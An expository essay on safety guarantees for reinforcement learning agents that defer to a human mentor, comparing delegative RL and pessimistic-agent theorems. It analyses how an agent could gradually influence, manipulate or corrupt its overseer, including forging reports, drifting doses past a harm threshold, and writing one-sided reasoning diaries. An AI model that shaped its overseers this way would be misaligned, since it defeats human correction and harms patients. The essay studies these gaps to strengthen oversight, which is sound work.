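# The fixed-mentor assumption in safety guarantees for agents that ask for help

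## Agents that ask a mentor, and what a fixed mentor means

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment and learns from the results which actions bring high reward. Some agents can also ask a mentor for help at any step. The mentor is a person or trusted system that either names an action or takes one on the agent's behalf. Researchers have proved that some of these agents come to perform about as well as the mentor. They have proved safety guarantees for others, showing that the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, or that it is very unlikely to be the first to cause something unprecedented. In each case the agent also asks less and less often as it learns.

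The proofs treat the mentor as one fixed rule for the whole run, but real supervisors see what a system has been doing and react to it. A doctor who oversees a dosing program will often start from yesterday's dose, and if the program chose that dose, it has already influenced the doctor's next answer. Whether a guarantee still holds under that influence depends on what the mentor's rule takes as input and on what the theorem compares the agent with.

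### Why trial and error is not enough

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. An agent starts in state s₁ and earns a reward of 1 on every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and earns 0 forever. The state s₂ is a *trap*, meaning a state from which the agent can never recover good performance. A second environment is the same except that the two actions are swapped. Before its first step, the agent has no data that could tell it which environment it is in. If it takes action a with probability p, it falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These probabilities sum to 1, so in at least one environment the agent has at least a 50% chance of falling into the trap on its first move. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because the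 agent can only find out which environment it is in by taking an action that might trap it.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the same difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem and list the assumptions that learning theory normally uses to avoid it. One is that someone periodically resets the agent to its starting state. Another is that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is repairable. A less obvious approach is to judge the agent only against what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. An agent that has entered Hell then passes, since every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to do well by this standard, over broad enough classes of environments, end up entering every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is hard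 to accept for a surgical robot or a spacecraft that no simulator models well enough.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general negative result about agents that are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in every computable environment their expected future reward approaches the best still achievable. Such an agent has to keep testing everything. The theorem's only assumption about the true environment is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with even a small fixed chance. For example, either the agent gets destroyed or it loses the ability to destroy itself,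 which for a capable agent in the real world implies a great loss of ability in general. The result does not apply to an agent that only aims to match a mentor, and Cohen and colleagues go on to build one.

A mentor helps by supplying knowledge that the agent could otherwise get only by risking the trap. In Kosoy's pair of environments, a single question on the first step is enough. A competent mentor takes action *a* in one environment and *b* in the other, so the agent learns which action is safe without trying the dangerous one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, have in mind mentors such as a human doctor who supervises AI doctors, or a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle in an emergency.

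Asking on every step would make the agent as safe as the mentor but save the mentor no work. So the agent has to apply what it learned from one answer to situations where it does not ask. Plaut and his co-authors do this with a measure of distance between situations. If the mentor called an action safe in one situation, it is probably safe in a very similar one. Kosoy and the Cohen papers use Bayesian beliefs about the mentor and the environment. Both methods assume a fixed mentor when they treat an old answer as evidence about what the mentor would answer now.

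### The terms of the guarantees

A *history* is the record of everything up to the present step. In Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), it contains the action, the observation that followed and the reward for each past step. A *policy* is a rule that takes a history, or some part of one, and returns an action or a probability for each action. The agent and the mentor each have a policy.

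A *query* is a step on which the agent asks. The *query rate* is the number of queries divided by the number of steps, T. The theorems require this rate, or in the Bayesian versions the probability of asking, to go to zero as T grows. The total number of queries can keep growing if it grows more slowly than T. For example, an agent might ask 1,000 times in a million steps and 10,000 times in a hundred million.

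*Regret* is the benchmark's performance minus the agent's. In most of these theorems the benchmark is the mentor, who need not be optimal; Kosoy uses the best possible policy instead. A great deal depends on where the theorem measures the mentor. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s, r for the reward, and sₜ and aₜ for the agent's state and action at step t. One definition asks what the mentor would have earned in the states the agent visited:

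Σ r(sₜ, m(sₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

The other runs the mentor separately from the same starting point, through states s′ₜ of the mentor's own making:

Σ r(s′ₜ, m(s′ₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Both are expected values. Suppose the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell. Under the separate-run definition, the agent's regret is T − 1, almost the largest possible. Plaut and colleagues note this when adopting that definition for their 2025 theorem. Under the same-states definition, the regret is close to zero, because the mentor would also earn nothing in Hell.

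The 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues does compare mentor and agent on the same inputs, but its reward on each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step. These rewards are multiplied together, so a single step into Hell ruins the agent's score. Cohen and Hutter restart the comparison at every step. They take the history so far, including the agent's mistakes, and ask how much reward the mentor would get by taking over from that point.

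*Realizability* is the assumption that the truth is among the candidates the agent considers. Plaut and colleagues give the agent a known class of policies and assume that the mentor's policy belongs to it. Cohen and Hutter make the same assumption about both the mentor and the environment, with a countable set of candidates for each. Kosoy's candidates form a finite list, and each pairs a guess about the environment with a guess about the advisor. Realizability alone doesn't require the mentor to be good, but it does require a mentor of a kind the agent can represent, which is a real restriction once the mentor reacts to the agent.

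### What the mentor's rule can depend on

The narrowest rule a mentor can follow depends only on the current input. In the 2024 catastrophe model, the mentor is a function from inputs to actions, so it always gives the same answer to the same input. Inputs can depend in any way on what happened before, so the agent can influence which inputs come up but not how the mentor answers a given one.

A state-based rule looks similar, but a state carries more information than an input does. In a Markov decision process, the standard model here, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects what the environment does next. Plaut and colleagues let an adversary choose the mentor's function of the state before the run begins, and the mentor then reports its value. Kosoy's advisor is also a function of the state, but it returns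 probabilities over actions. In her model the agent's own record also contains the advisor's most recent action, but the advisor has no memory because its rule does not take that record as input.

Cohen and Hutter go much further by letting the mentor's policy depend on the entire history. This covers a doctor who looks at the trend over the past month, or who has become more relaxed after a long run of good results. A later paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), adds to each step of the record whether the imitator or the demonstrator (its word for the mentor) chose the action. That matters if knowing that the program filled in a chart changes how carefully a doctor checks it.

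These classes overlap. As Cohen and colleagues remark, the whole history can be called the state, which makes every history-based mentor state-based. But then no state ever occurs twice, so a theorem that needs a finite number of states no longer applies. A smaller change is to add to the state only the part of the past the mentor reacts to, such as yesterday's dose.

Finally, a mentor may act on private information that appears nowhere in the agent's record. None of the definitions above fully allows for this. If the private information is only the doctor's mood, the damage may be small, because one can average over moods and treat the doctor as a random function of the history. The problem is worse when the private information also bears on the patient. Suppose the doctor orders 15 mg because she has seen a blood test that the program has not, and her patients do well on that dose. A program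 that learns "15 mg goes well" and gives the dose to patients without such a test result may harm them. Cohen and Hutter's environment responds to the history and the action, regardless of who chose the action or why, so it cannot represent the difference. The environment in the imitation paper can respond to who chose the action, which captures part of the difference.

So "fixed" covers a wide range of mentors. Cohen and colleagues note that a learning agent's policy is a single function of the history, but that function can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and quite differently on longer ones. A mentor's policy is also a function of the history, so a doctor who grows careless, gradually adopts the program's habits or loses patience with it can still be a fixed mentor. The function stays the same while its input, which includes the agent's past actions, changes. Two agents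 can ask the same fixed mentor the same question today and get different answers because they behaved differently last week.

A fixed input-based mentor must therefore give the same answer to the same question no matter what came before, which is a strong assumption to make about a person. Fixedness is a weak assumption for a history-based mentor, because almost any consistent pattern of behaviour satisfies it. This makes a theorem about a history-based mentor easier to apply, but for the same reason its conclusion may be less useful than it first appears.

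### The dose example

In a hypothetical case, a program sets a patient's daily dose and can ask a doctor for help. Treatment starts at 10 mg, and doses above 25 mg are harmful. When asked, the doctor starts from yesterday's dose, whether the program or the doctor chose it.

In the random version the doctor changes yesterday's dose by −0.5, 0 or +0.5 mg, each with a chance of one in three. Left alone for 30 days, she will typically end up within 2 or 3 mg of where she began. To reach 25 mg in those 30 days she would have to add 0.5 every single day, which has probability 3⁻³⁰, about 5 in 10¹⁵. A program that always adds 0.5 gets there in 30 days with certainty. And on each of those days it did something the doctor herself would have done with probability one third, given the chart in front of her. No single day looks wrong. (Over several years the doctor's own dose would wander a long way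 as well, since nothing in her rule pulls it back to 10. The contrast is about the first month.)

In the deterministic version, the doctor repeats yesterday's dose exactly. Working alone, she gives 10 mg forever. If a program raises the dose on days when it does not ask her, she repeats the raised dose when it next asks and never reverses an increase.

In both versions the doctor is a fixed mentor. Her rule is the same on day 1 and on day 300.

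### Three ways a guarantee can fail

Most directly, **a step of the proof becomes invalid**. Suppose the agent's input is only the patient's blood reading, and the doctor follows the deterministic rule. On day 1 the reading is 7 and she says 10 mg. Three weeks later the program has raised the dose to 20 mg, the reading is 7 again, and she says 20 mg. No function of the reading gives both answers, so no policy in a class of input-based policies matches the doctor, and realizability is false. The proofs in both papers by Plaut and his co-authors use realizability to limit how often the agent's action can differ from the mentor's, and that limit no longer follows. The agent may still do well, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

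The obvious repair is to add yesterday's dose to the input. The doctor is then an ordinary function of what the agent sees, so the proof no longer fails on realizability. But the benchmark can now get worse along with the mentor. Suppose the program adds 0.5 mg a day for 31 days, reaches 25.5 mg and stays there for the rest of the year, and each day above 25 mg counts as a loss of 1. The patient spends 335 days in the harmful range. Measured in the agent's own states, the regret is only 1, because on day 31 the doctor would have repeated 25 mg while the program gave 25.5 mg, and from day 32 on the doctor would have repeated 25.5 mg too. Measured against a separate run in which the doctor stays at 10 mg, the regret is 335.

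A guarantee that average regret goes to zero in the agent's own states permits this outcome. So does Cohen and Hutter's comparison, because a doctor who takes over a chart that reads 25.5 will carry on at 25.5. A stricter guarantee, which drives total regret to zero, would rule out the one bad step on day 31. It would still not penalize the agent for the 30 earlier increases, all of which stayed below the harmful range. The separate-run benchmark does not get worse when the agent's situation does, and neither does the benchmark used in policy regret, which also accounts for how others would have reacted to a different course from the start. This makes a theorem with either benchmark harder to prove for a mentor who reacts.

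The theorem can also hold, and the benchmark can be irrelevant, while **the assumption that the mentor can be trusted is false on the histories the agent creates**. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently cautious agent will not cause an event that has not happened yet, unless the mentor selects the action. To conclude that a catastrophe probably won't happen, they also assume that we trust the mentor not to cause it.

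Suppose that, with the random version of the doctor, the program has reached 25 mg after 30 days without harming anyone. On day 31 it asks the doctor what to do, as a cautious agent should when it is about to go beyond what it knows. With probability one third, she orders 25.5 mg, which harms the patient. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because the program did not cause the harm. Before the program arrived, the doctor's record gave every reason to trust her over a month of treatment. But that record came from charts that stayed near 10 mg, so it contains practically no evidence about what she does when the chart shows 25 mg.

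## Delegative reinforcement learning: an advisor who never enters a trap

In *delegative reinforcement learning* (DRL), the agent can hand over any single step to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The main theorem compares the agent with the best policy anyone could have followed from the first step, so the benchmark does not drop if the mentor gets worse. But Kosoy assumes that the advisor avoids traps in every state of the environment, including states the advisor would never reach alone. If a dose above 25 mg can do permanent damage, the doctor who might order 25.5 mg when the chart shows 25 mg violates that assumption.

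### What the advisor must do

The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the reward of each state, between 0 and 1, but not how its actions change the state. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, so with γ just below 1 the agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. When the agent delegates in state s, the advisor takes action a with probability υ(a | s), and the agent sees the action and the new state.

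To define which actions lead into traps, Kosoy looks at the best value still achievable. V(s) is the most an agent could collect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the most it could collect after first taking action a. As γ approaches 1, temporary losses stop mattering and only permanent ones remain. An action is safe in s if Q(s, a) equals V(s) in that limit. (A wasted week is safe in this sense, but a destroyed kidney is not.) An advisor is *ε-sane* if two conditions hold in every state:

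- the advisor never takes an unsafe action, so υ(a | s) = 0 for each of them;
- with probability greater than ε, the advisor takes some action that is optimal for long planning horizons.

The second condition is weak. Where nothing can go permanently wrong, an advisor who picks among three actions at random is ε-sane for any ε below one third. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would earn much less reward than it could, so it has to learn from the advisor and then do better.

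The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and gives each the same probability. The list must include the true hypothesis, and the advisor must be ε-sane under every hypothesis on it.

### The algorithm

The agent works in intervals of T steps and repeats the following procedure.

1. At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and follows a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
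2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If under any of them the advisor would never take that action in that state, the agent delegates.
3. After each step, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The dose example shows how the check works. To turn the harm into a trap, suppose the program considers two hypotheses. Under the *risk* hypothesis, each dose above 25 mg has a one-in-ten chance of causing permanent kidney damage. Under the *no-risk* hypothesis, higher doses simply work better. If yesterday's dose was below 25 mg, the doctor lowers, repeats or raises it with equal probability under both hypotheses. If it was 25 mg, a sane doctor would still do this under the no-risk hypothesis, but under the risk hypothesis she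 would only lower or repeat it, each with probability one half.

When the program follows the no-risk hypothesis, it raises the dose to 25 mg without asking, because the doctor might have taken each of those steps under either hypothesis. At 25 mg the check fails and the program asks. If the doctor raises the dose, the program drops the risk hypothesis, which rules out that step. If she doesn't, the odds of the no-risk hypothesis fall by a third. With even starting odds and η = 0.05, eight such answers are enough for the program to drop the no-risk hypothesis, so it learns about the trap without entering it.

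### The bound and its proof

For γ close enough to 1 and suitable values of η and T, Kosoy's bound is

regret ≤ C · [N⁶ ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t̄ measures how much harm a mistake can do when it is not permanent. Regret ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound limits the share of the achievable reward that the agent misses. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound falls by a factor of ten, but the number of delegations grows roughly tenfold. The designer has to choose the horizon in advance, because η and T depend on it.

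The number of states does not appear in the bound. This helps when the mentor reacts to the past, because adding yesterday's dose to the state does not in itself weaken the bound. Adding it may still weaken the bound indirectly if the agent then needs more hypotheses or if recovering from mistakes takes longer.

The proof uses the advisor's sanity to show that the agent stays out of traps. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it is safe. Delegated actions are safe because the advisor takes them. So no step, whether the agent or the advisor takes it, reduces the long-run value the agent can expect, and the proof only has to count temporary losses. The agent might drop the true hypothesis by bad luck, but with probability at most η(N − 1), and η shrinks as the horizon grows.

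Kosoy uses an information argument to limit the number of delegations. When the agent delegates because its preferred action failed the check, two hypotheses, each with probability at least η, disagree about the advisor. One implies that the advisor never takes the action, while the one the agent is following gives it a chance above ε. The advisor's answer therefore provides a minimum amount of information, roughly proportional to ηε. The agent starts with uncertainty ln N, so it can expect to delegate at most on the order of ln N/(ηε) times. This argument needs a single advisor policy, chosen once from the list. If the advisor switches to a policy outside the list, new uncertainty can keep arising and the limit no longer holds.

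### What an observed action proves

The agent's safety depends on one inference, that action a is safe in state s if the advisor took it there. Whether an action leads into a trap depends on how the environment responds, which never changes in this model. So an old answer from the advisor can be useful even if it no longer predicts what the advisor would do today.

Suppose a doctor is sane for a year and then becomes careless. If she raised a patient's dose from 19.5 to 20 mg in March, that step is still safe in December, whatever she would order now. This assumes the state includes everything relevant about the patient. If the patient's kidneys have weakened since March, the state has changed, and the March entry doesn't show that the same step is safe in December.

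Only the answers she gives after the change are misleading, but they can do a lot of damage because the program combines all its evidence into one set of beliefs without recording how old each piece is. Suppose the risk hypothesis is true, and the doctor has declined six times to go above 25 mg, which has reduced the probability of the no-risk hypothesis to about 8%. Then, having become careless, she orders 25.5 mg. A sane doctor would never do this under the risk hypothesis, so if the patient escapes permanent damage that day, as nine in ten do, the program drops that hypothesis and keeps the false one. It can now keep the dose above 25 mg without asking, and over ten further days the chance of permanent damage is about 65%. If the patient is permanently damaged on the first day, neither hypothesis can explain what happened. Kosoy does not specify what the algorithm does in that case, because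 it cannot arise while the truth is on the list.

The result is much the same in the random version of the dose example, where the doctor never changes her rule. The steps that take the program to 25 mg all pass the check, and at that dose it asks her. She still raises the dose with probability one third, so the chance that she raises it before giving the eight answers needed to rule out the no-risk hypothesis is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%. Delegating is then the most dangerous thing the program can do, although the proof relies on delegation always being safe.

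### Other versions of the assumption

The 2019 paper assumes, for convenience, that the advisor's rule depends only on the current state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) had already proved a bound with the same (1 − γ)^(1/4) rate for an advisor whose policy can depend on the whole history. The doctor's behaviour may therefore change as the record grows, but after every history the environment allows, she must avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. A doctor who never raises a dose of 24 mg or more, and always lowers one above 25 mg, would meet the safety condition even if the program's past doses influenced everything else she did.

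One step in the 2017 proof sets aside only states that no sequence of actions can reach from the start. It keeps states that the doctor would practically never reach but the program can, such as 25 mg, so her behaviour there counts. Cohen objected in a comment on Kosoy's post that the step might leave only a single state, and that the result seemed to apply only to environments where every state is reachable from every other. The objection looks mistaken, because the step doesn't remove a trap that is one move from the start.

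*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy's first version of the theory, puts a different requirement on the advisor. The agent cannot see the reward and has to infer what is good from the advisor's choices, and the environment need not be a Markov decision process. The advisor may take any action with some probability, but must rank actions by value. If an action gives up value V − Q, its probability can be at most exp(−β(V − Q)) times that of the advisor's most likely action. Here β measures how rational the advisor is, and it must grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the planning horizon.

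Kosoy gives an example with three actions. Action 0 leads into a trap, action 1 earns nothing, and action 2 earns 1. With a horizon of a million steps and β at 10,000, about the minimum, the advisor enters the trap with probability at most e^(−10,000) on each step, yet may prefer action 2 to action 1 by only 1%. This advisor earns about half of what is possible. The agent learns which action the advisor chooses most often and eventually earns nearly all of what is possible, after a number of delegations on the order of t^(2/3). So the inverse version allows a minute chance of entering a trap instead of none, but it also requires the advisor's preferences to be right even where little is at stake. The doctor's one in three at 25 mg is far too high for either version.

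*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a later post by Kosoy, relaxes the safety condition. If a catastrophe could happen at any moment, a sane advisor would already have to be doing everything possible to prevent it, so the agent could add no protection. Kosoy therefore divides the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones, and lets the advisor lose long-term value at a small rate δ in the dangerous ones. In her example, only an n-digit binary code can avert a disaster that strikes with probability n⁻⁵ on each step. The advisor recognises the right code but searches for it at random, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, so the disaster almost certainly comes first. The agent can learn to enter the code directly, and its chance of disaster goes to zero as n grows.

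This version doesn't cover the doctor either. In the cases Kosoy considers most interesting, the regret bound is proportional to δ · τ^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−3/4), where τ is the expected time the best policy needs to end the danger. With a planning horizon of 10,000 steps, the last factor is 1,000, so δ must be well below one in a thousand for the bound to be informative. At 25 mg, the doctor has a one in three chance of ordering an unsafe dose, which is far too high.

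### Influence on the advisor as a trap

Kosoy recognises that an agent might influence its advisor. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* she lists sabotaging the channel that carries the operator's data, manipulating the operator, and replacing the operator with someone else. A state in which any of this has happened is a *corrupt state*, where the advisor can behave arbitrarily.

The history-based theorem handles corruption by placing conditions only on the uncorrupted states. In those states, the advisor must be sane, no action the advisor might take can lead to a corrupt state, and some nearly optimal action must be certain to avoid corruption. Kosoy then replaces all the corrupt states with one inescapable state where the reward is 0. This makes corruption a trap like any other, so the original theorem applies. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence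 Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, says that she left this result out of the 2019 paper for lack of space. It also says that, under certain assumptions, DRL ensures that no one ever tampers with the agent's reward or advice channel. "Ever" is too strong, since the bound only makes the expected loss small and the algorithm takes calculated risks. One of the assumptions is that the advisor will not lead the agent into corruption.

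The approach works well for sudden influence. Suppose the program could forge a laboratory report, which would make the doctor's later orders worthless. The doctor would never forge one herself. If the program's hypotheses include one in which forgery corrupts her orders, forging fails the check and the program delegates to her. It sees her do something else and learns not to forge reports.

When influence is gradual, it can be impossible to separate corrupt states from uncorrupted ones in a way that satisfies Kosoy's conditions. In the random version of the dose example, treatment starts at 10 mg, so 10 mg must count as uncorrupted. The doctor might add 0.5 mg there, and the conditions don't allow her own actions to lead to corruption, so 10.5 mg must be uncorrupted too. The same argument applies at each step up to 25 mg, where she might take an unsafe action, which the conditions forbid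 in an uncorrupted state.

The doctor who always repeats yesterday's dose is easier to handle. Every chart that doesn't read 10 mg can be classed as corrupt, because she never leaves 10 mg on her own. If 10 mg is also the best dose, all the theorem's conditions hold. A program running Kosoy's algorithm would ask before changing the dose, see that the doctor never changes it, and stay at 10 mg, so it would not make the unasked increases in the original example. But if 12 mg would be better, the doctor never takes an optimal action, so the theorem does not apply.

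Another post by Kosoy, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, also allows for partial corruption in delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL). A partly corrupted advisor may misjudge the value of every later action by up to δ. On the way to that state, the advisor must have shown enough extra reluctance to outweigh all the misjudgments that could follow. Early in a run, these add up to about δ times the planning horizon. The reluctance can be spread over many small steps, so gradual influence is acceptable if the advisor resists along the way. The doctor in the random version shows no reluctance, since she is as likely to raise the dose as to lower it.

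Small, delayed losses also pose a more general difficulty. A finite Markov decision process has only finitely many pairs of states and actions, so there is a minimum amount of long-term value that an unsafe action can destroy. Other environments have no such minimum. In *Why DRL doesn’t work for arbitrary environments*, Kosoy constructs two environments, each with its own advisor, that no single agent can learn to handle, because once it has taken the harmful action it is too late to do anything. She considers requiring the advisor to rule out losses that are small but far in the future, and worries that this may be too stringent. An advisor whose judgment worsens slightly each year might cause such losses.

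Influence that leaves no trace in the record does not fit the model. In the history-based version, the state is a function of the recorded actions and observations. Suppose the doctor stops opening laboratory reports because the program has been right for so long, and nothing in the record shows when she stopped. The doctor may then be careful or careless under the same recorded history. Averaging over the two possibilities does not help, because even a 1% chance that she has stopped checking gives an unsafe order a positive probability, and DRL requires that probability to be exactly zero. The post on the inverse version mentions corruption that depends on unobservable random events, but leaves it for future work.

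### The advisor's competence

Kosoy herself called the conditions on uncorrupted states unrealistic for human advisors. In an online discussion of her research, a commenter asked why anyone should expect an advisor to reliably avoid catastrophic actions. An advisor working alongside an AI system might have to understand much of the system's reasoning, including its model of the world, to know which actions are catastrophic.

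Kosoy accepted that this was a real problem. In her restatement, an advisor who is sane when acting alone may not be sane when taking over from an AI system. Even if the system has acted exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor doesn't know its reasons and so cannot pick up the plan in the middle. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary of the reasoning behind each plan, with the diary counted as part of the environment. Because the agent takes only actions that the advisor might take, it would have to keep the diary in the same way, and the advisor could then read the reasons for the current situation. She had no formal analysis of this idea.

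The commenter thought the diary answered only part of the objection, because the system might change the world in ways the advisor doesn't understand, for example by building a nuclear reactor. Kosoy answered that the advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the agent would not build one either. That follows if the advisor stops whenever an explanation is missing. In a later exchange she conceded that the diary did not protect enough against manipulation, since a system could write down every argument the advisor might have thought of for a plan and leave out all the arguments against it.

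A diary would help a doctor who reads it and asks why the dose has risen by 15 mg in a month. It would help the doctor in the random version less, because she might write "Tolerated yesterday's dose, raised by 0.5 mg" herself on any of the 30 days, and it would be true each time.

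## The pessimistic agent: a mentor who sees the whole history

Kosoy's theorem needs an advisor who never takes an unsafe action in any uncorrupted state. Cohen and Hutter assume much less. Their mentor can react to anything in the history and can even be a poor decision-maker, as long as the mentor's rule is among the agent's candidates. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would, that it asks less and less often, and that the agent itself will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. But the guarantee about new events does not cover what the mentor does when the agent asks, so a doctor whose orders depend on past doses can still cause harm when asked.

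### How the agent works

The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run in general, because it reasons about an infinite list of possible worlds. Each *world-model* on the list uses the history and the latest action to assign a probability to every possible observation and reward. The list must include the true environment, where every reward is between some small positive number and 1. The agent also has a list of *mentor-models*, which are policies the mentor might be following. At every step, the agent does the following:

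1. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. World-models gain or lose weight according to how well they predicted the latest observation and reward. Mentor-models do so only after a query, according to how well they predicted the mentor's action.
2. It ranks the world-models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
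3. It rates every plan by its value in the worst of these worlds, where value means expected discounted future reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It chooses the plan with the best rating, and this rating is the *pessimistic value*.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and works out what that mentor would earn in that world from the current history onwards. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount Z, it asks the mentor. It also asks if every plan has a pessimistic value of 0.
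5. If it doesn't ask, it takes the next action in its plan.

Suppose a patient has never received more than 12 mg, and the program is considering 12.5 mg. Staying at 12 mg is worth 0.60 in every model. The higher dose is worth 0.80 in model A, which has weight 0.60, and 0.65 in model B, which has weight 0.30. In model C, which has weight 0.07, any dose above 12 mg ends all reward, so the higher dose is worth 0. If β is 0.85, models A and B have enough combined weight (0.90), the worst case for the higher dose is 0.65, and the program raises the dose. If β is 0.95, the program must also include model C, the worst case drops to 0, and the program stays at 12 mg.

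The cautious program then decides whether to ask. Suppose it draws model A and a mentor-model that sometimes raises the dose, and that following this mentor-model would earn 0.70 in that world. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the program asks with probability 5%, the chance that Z is below 0.10.

The program is much less pessimistic about the mentor's actions than about its own new ones. It evaluates its own plan in the worst world in the set, but evaluates the mentor in a single world drawn at random. Here it draws model C only 7% of the time, so it usually considers the doctor's advice in a world where higher doses are better.

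### Matching the mentor

*Corollary 6* compares two values from the same history h. V_agent(h) is the true value of the agent's own plan, and V_mentor(h) is what the mentor would earn by taking over at h for good. With probability 1,

lim inf (V_agent(hₜ) − V_mentor(hₜ)) ≥ 0 as t → ∞

so any remaining advantage of the mentor shrinks to nothing. *Corollary 7* adds that the probability of asking goes to 0, again with probability 1. Neither result gives a rate. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bound for agents in environments this general.

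The proof of Corollary 6 uses the mentor's policy at several points.

- The true world-model and the true mentor-model keep some minimum weight forever. This follows because the inverse of the truth's weight is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.
- Suppose the mentor would do better than the agent by some fixed margin again and again. The agent draws the true pair of models with at least a fixed probability, notices the margin and asks. Sometimes it asks for many steps in a row.
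- These runs of queries teach the agent what the mentor's way of acting leads to. In time, all the world-models in its top set give nearly correct predictions about copying the mentor for k steps.
- The agent's plan has the best pessimistic value, so it can't do much worse than copying the mentor for k steps and then continuing with its own plan. The mentor's advantage must therefore come from later steps. This holds for every k, but discounting limits the value of everything more than k steps ahead to γᵏ, which goes to 0. So the margin cannot persist.

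Corollary 7 follows because finitely many pairs of models end up with almost all the weight. The mentor's advantage has disappeared in each of these pairs, so the agent rarely has a reason to ask.

The mentor's behaviour may change during the run, as long as the list contains a single function of the history that describes all of that behaviour. Both versions of the doctor in the dose example meet this condition.

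The comparison in Corollary 6 starts from the agent's own history, so the agent's past effects on the mentor do not count against it. If a year of the program's routine successes has made a careful doctor careless, the program only has to match the careless doctor. Under the separate-run regret of Plaut and colleagues, that change would count against the program.

### Mentors who react to questions

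No published theorem extends these corollaries to a mentor who reacts to the questions themselves. The difficulty in the proof is that the model's history contains actions, observations and rewards, but doesn't record who chose each action.

Suppose a doctor thinks carefully about the first ten questions each month and approves whatever the agent suggests after that. Two runs can produce identical charts but different numbers of questions, so she may give different answers to the same history. Her answers are then not a function of the history, and the first step of the proof fails. The agent may lose confidence in every reasonable description of her, in which case it is not guaranteed to notice when she could do better.

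Averaging over the number of questions does not solve this. For a given program, the mentor gives each answer with some average frequency after a given history. But the program updates its beliefs on the particular days when it asks, and the average leaves out how many questions came before each one. The average also depends on how often the program asks, which depends on what it believes about her.

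A better remedy is to record in the history who chose each action, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do in their imitation paper. The behavior of the doctor who stops thinking after ten questions is then an ordinary function of the history, so the first step of the proof works again. The later steps seem to work too, provided only the mentor-models can use this information.

If the world-models can use them as well, the list will include a world in which 12 mg is harmless when the doctor orders it and disastrous when the program does. Nothing the program observes after a query can refute that world. It could stay in the top set indefinitely and make copying the doctor look worthless, so the program could no longer be guaranteed to do at least as well as a copy of the doctor.

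Marking the history also changes what Corollary 6 means. If the mentor takes over for good, every later step counts as a query, so the program has to match the doctor as she would be if it asked her every day, which in this example is when she is least careful. The corollary doesn't require the program to match how she performs when asked twice a week, even though she may be excellent then. It also doesn't protect against the doctor losing her skill because the program seldom asks her, since the benchmark falls as her skill does.

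### Mentors with private information

Marking the history helps less when the doctor knows something about the patient that the agent cannot see. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) simulate a doctor who decides at each visit whether to give a drug. She sees the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and financial situation, while the agent sees only the corticosteroid level. Even with a complete and correct model of how the patient responds, the agent does no better than choosing at random.

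The physician does even worse than that. But an agent that sees her intended decision before acting, and can overrule it, does better than all the others, because her choice reveals something about facts the agent can't observe. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an agent can ignore human advice without loss if the human's decision depends only on things the agent also observes. Otherwise the advice may remain useful no matter how much the agent has learned.

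In a simpler example, a patient needs either a drug or rest each day, with equal probability. The doctor can tell which, but the program can't. The right treatment earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0.1, so the doctor earns 1 a day and the program, acting alone, earns 0.55 on average. No program can match her and also stop asking. Corollaries 6 and 7 together imply that the program will do both, so one of their assumptions must be false here.

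The assumption that the true environment is on the list of world-models is false. A world-model gives one probability that the drug will work for a patient with this chart, regardless of who chooses the drug. In reality, the drug always works when the doctor chooses it but works only half the time when the program does.

World-models that use the marks could represent the difference. The program would then learn that the doctor's choices are worth 0.45 more than its own. With Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, it would keep asking on 22.5% of days and earn about 0.65 a day. Both corollaries would be false even though its beliefs were correct. It would do better to ask every day, or to look at the doctor's intended decision before acting, as in Zhang and Bareinboim, but either would use her time on every step. Zhang and Bareinboim also study how an agent should use a limited budget of advice.

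### The precedent theorem

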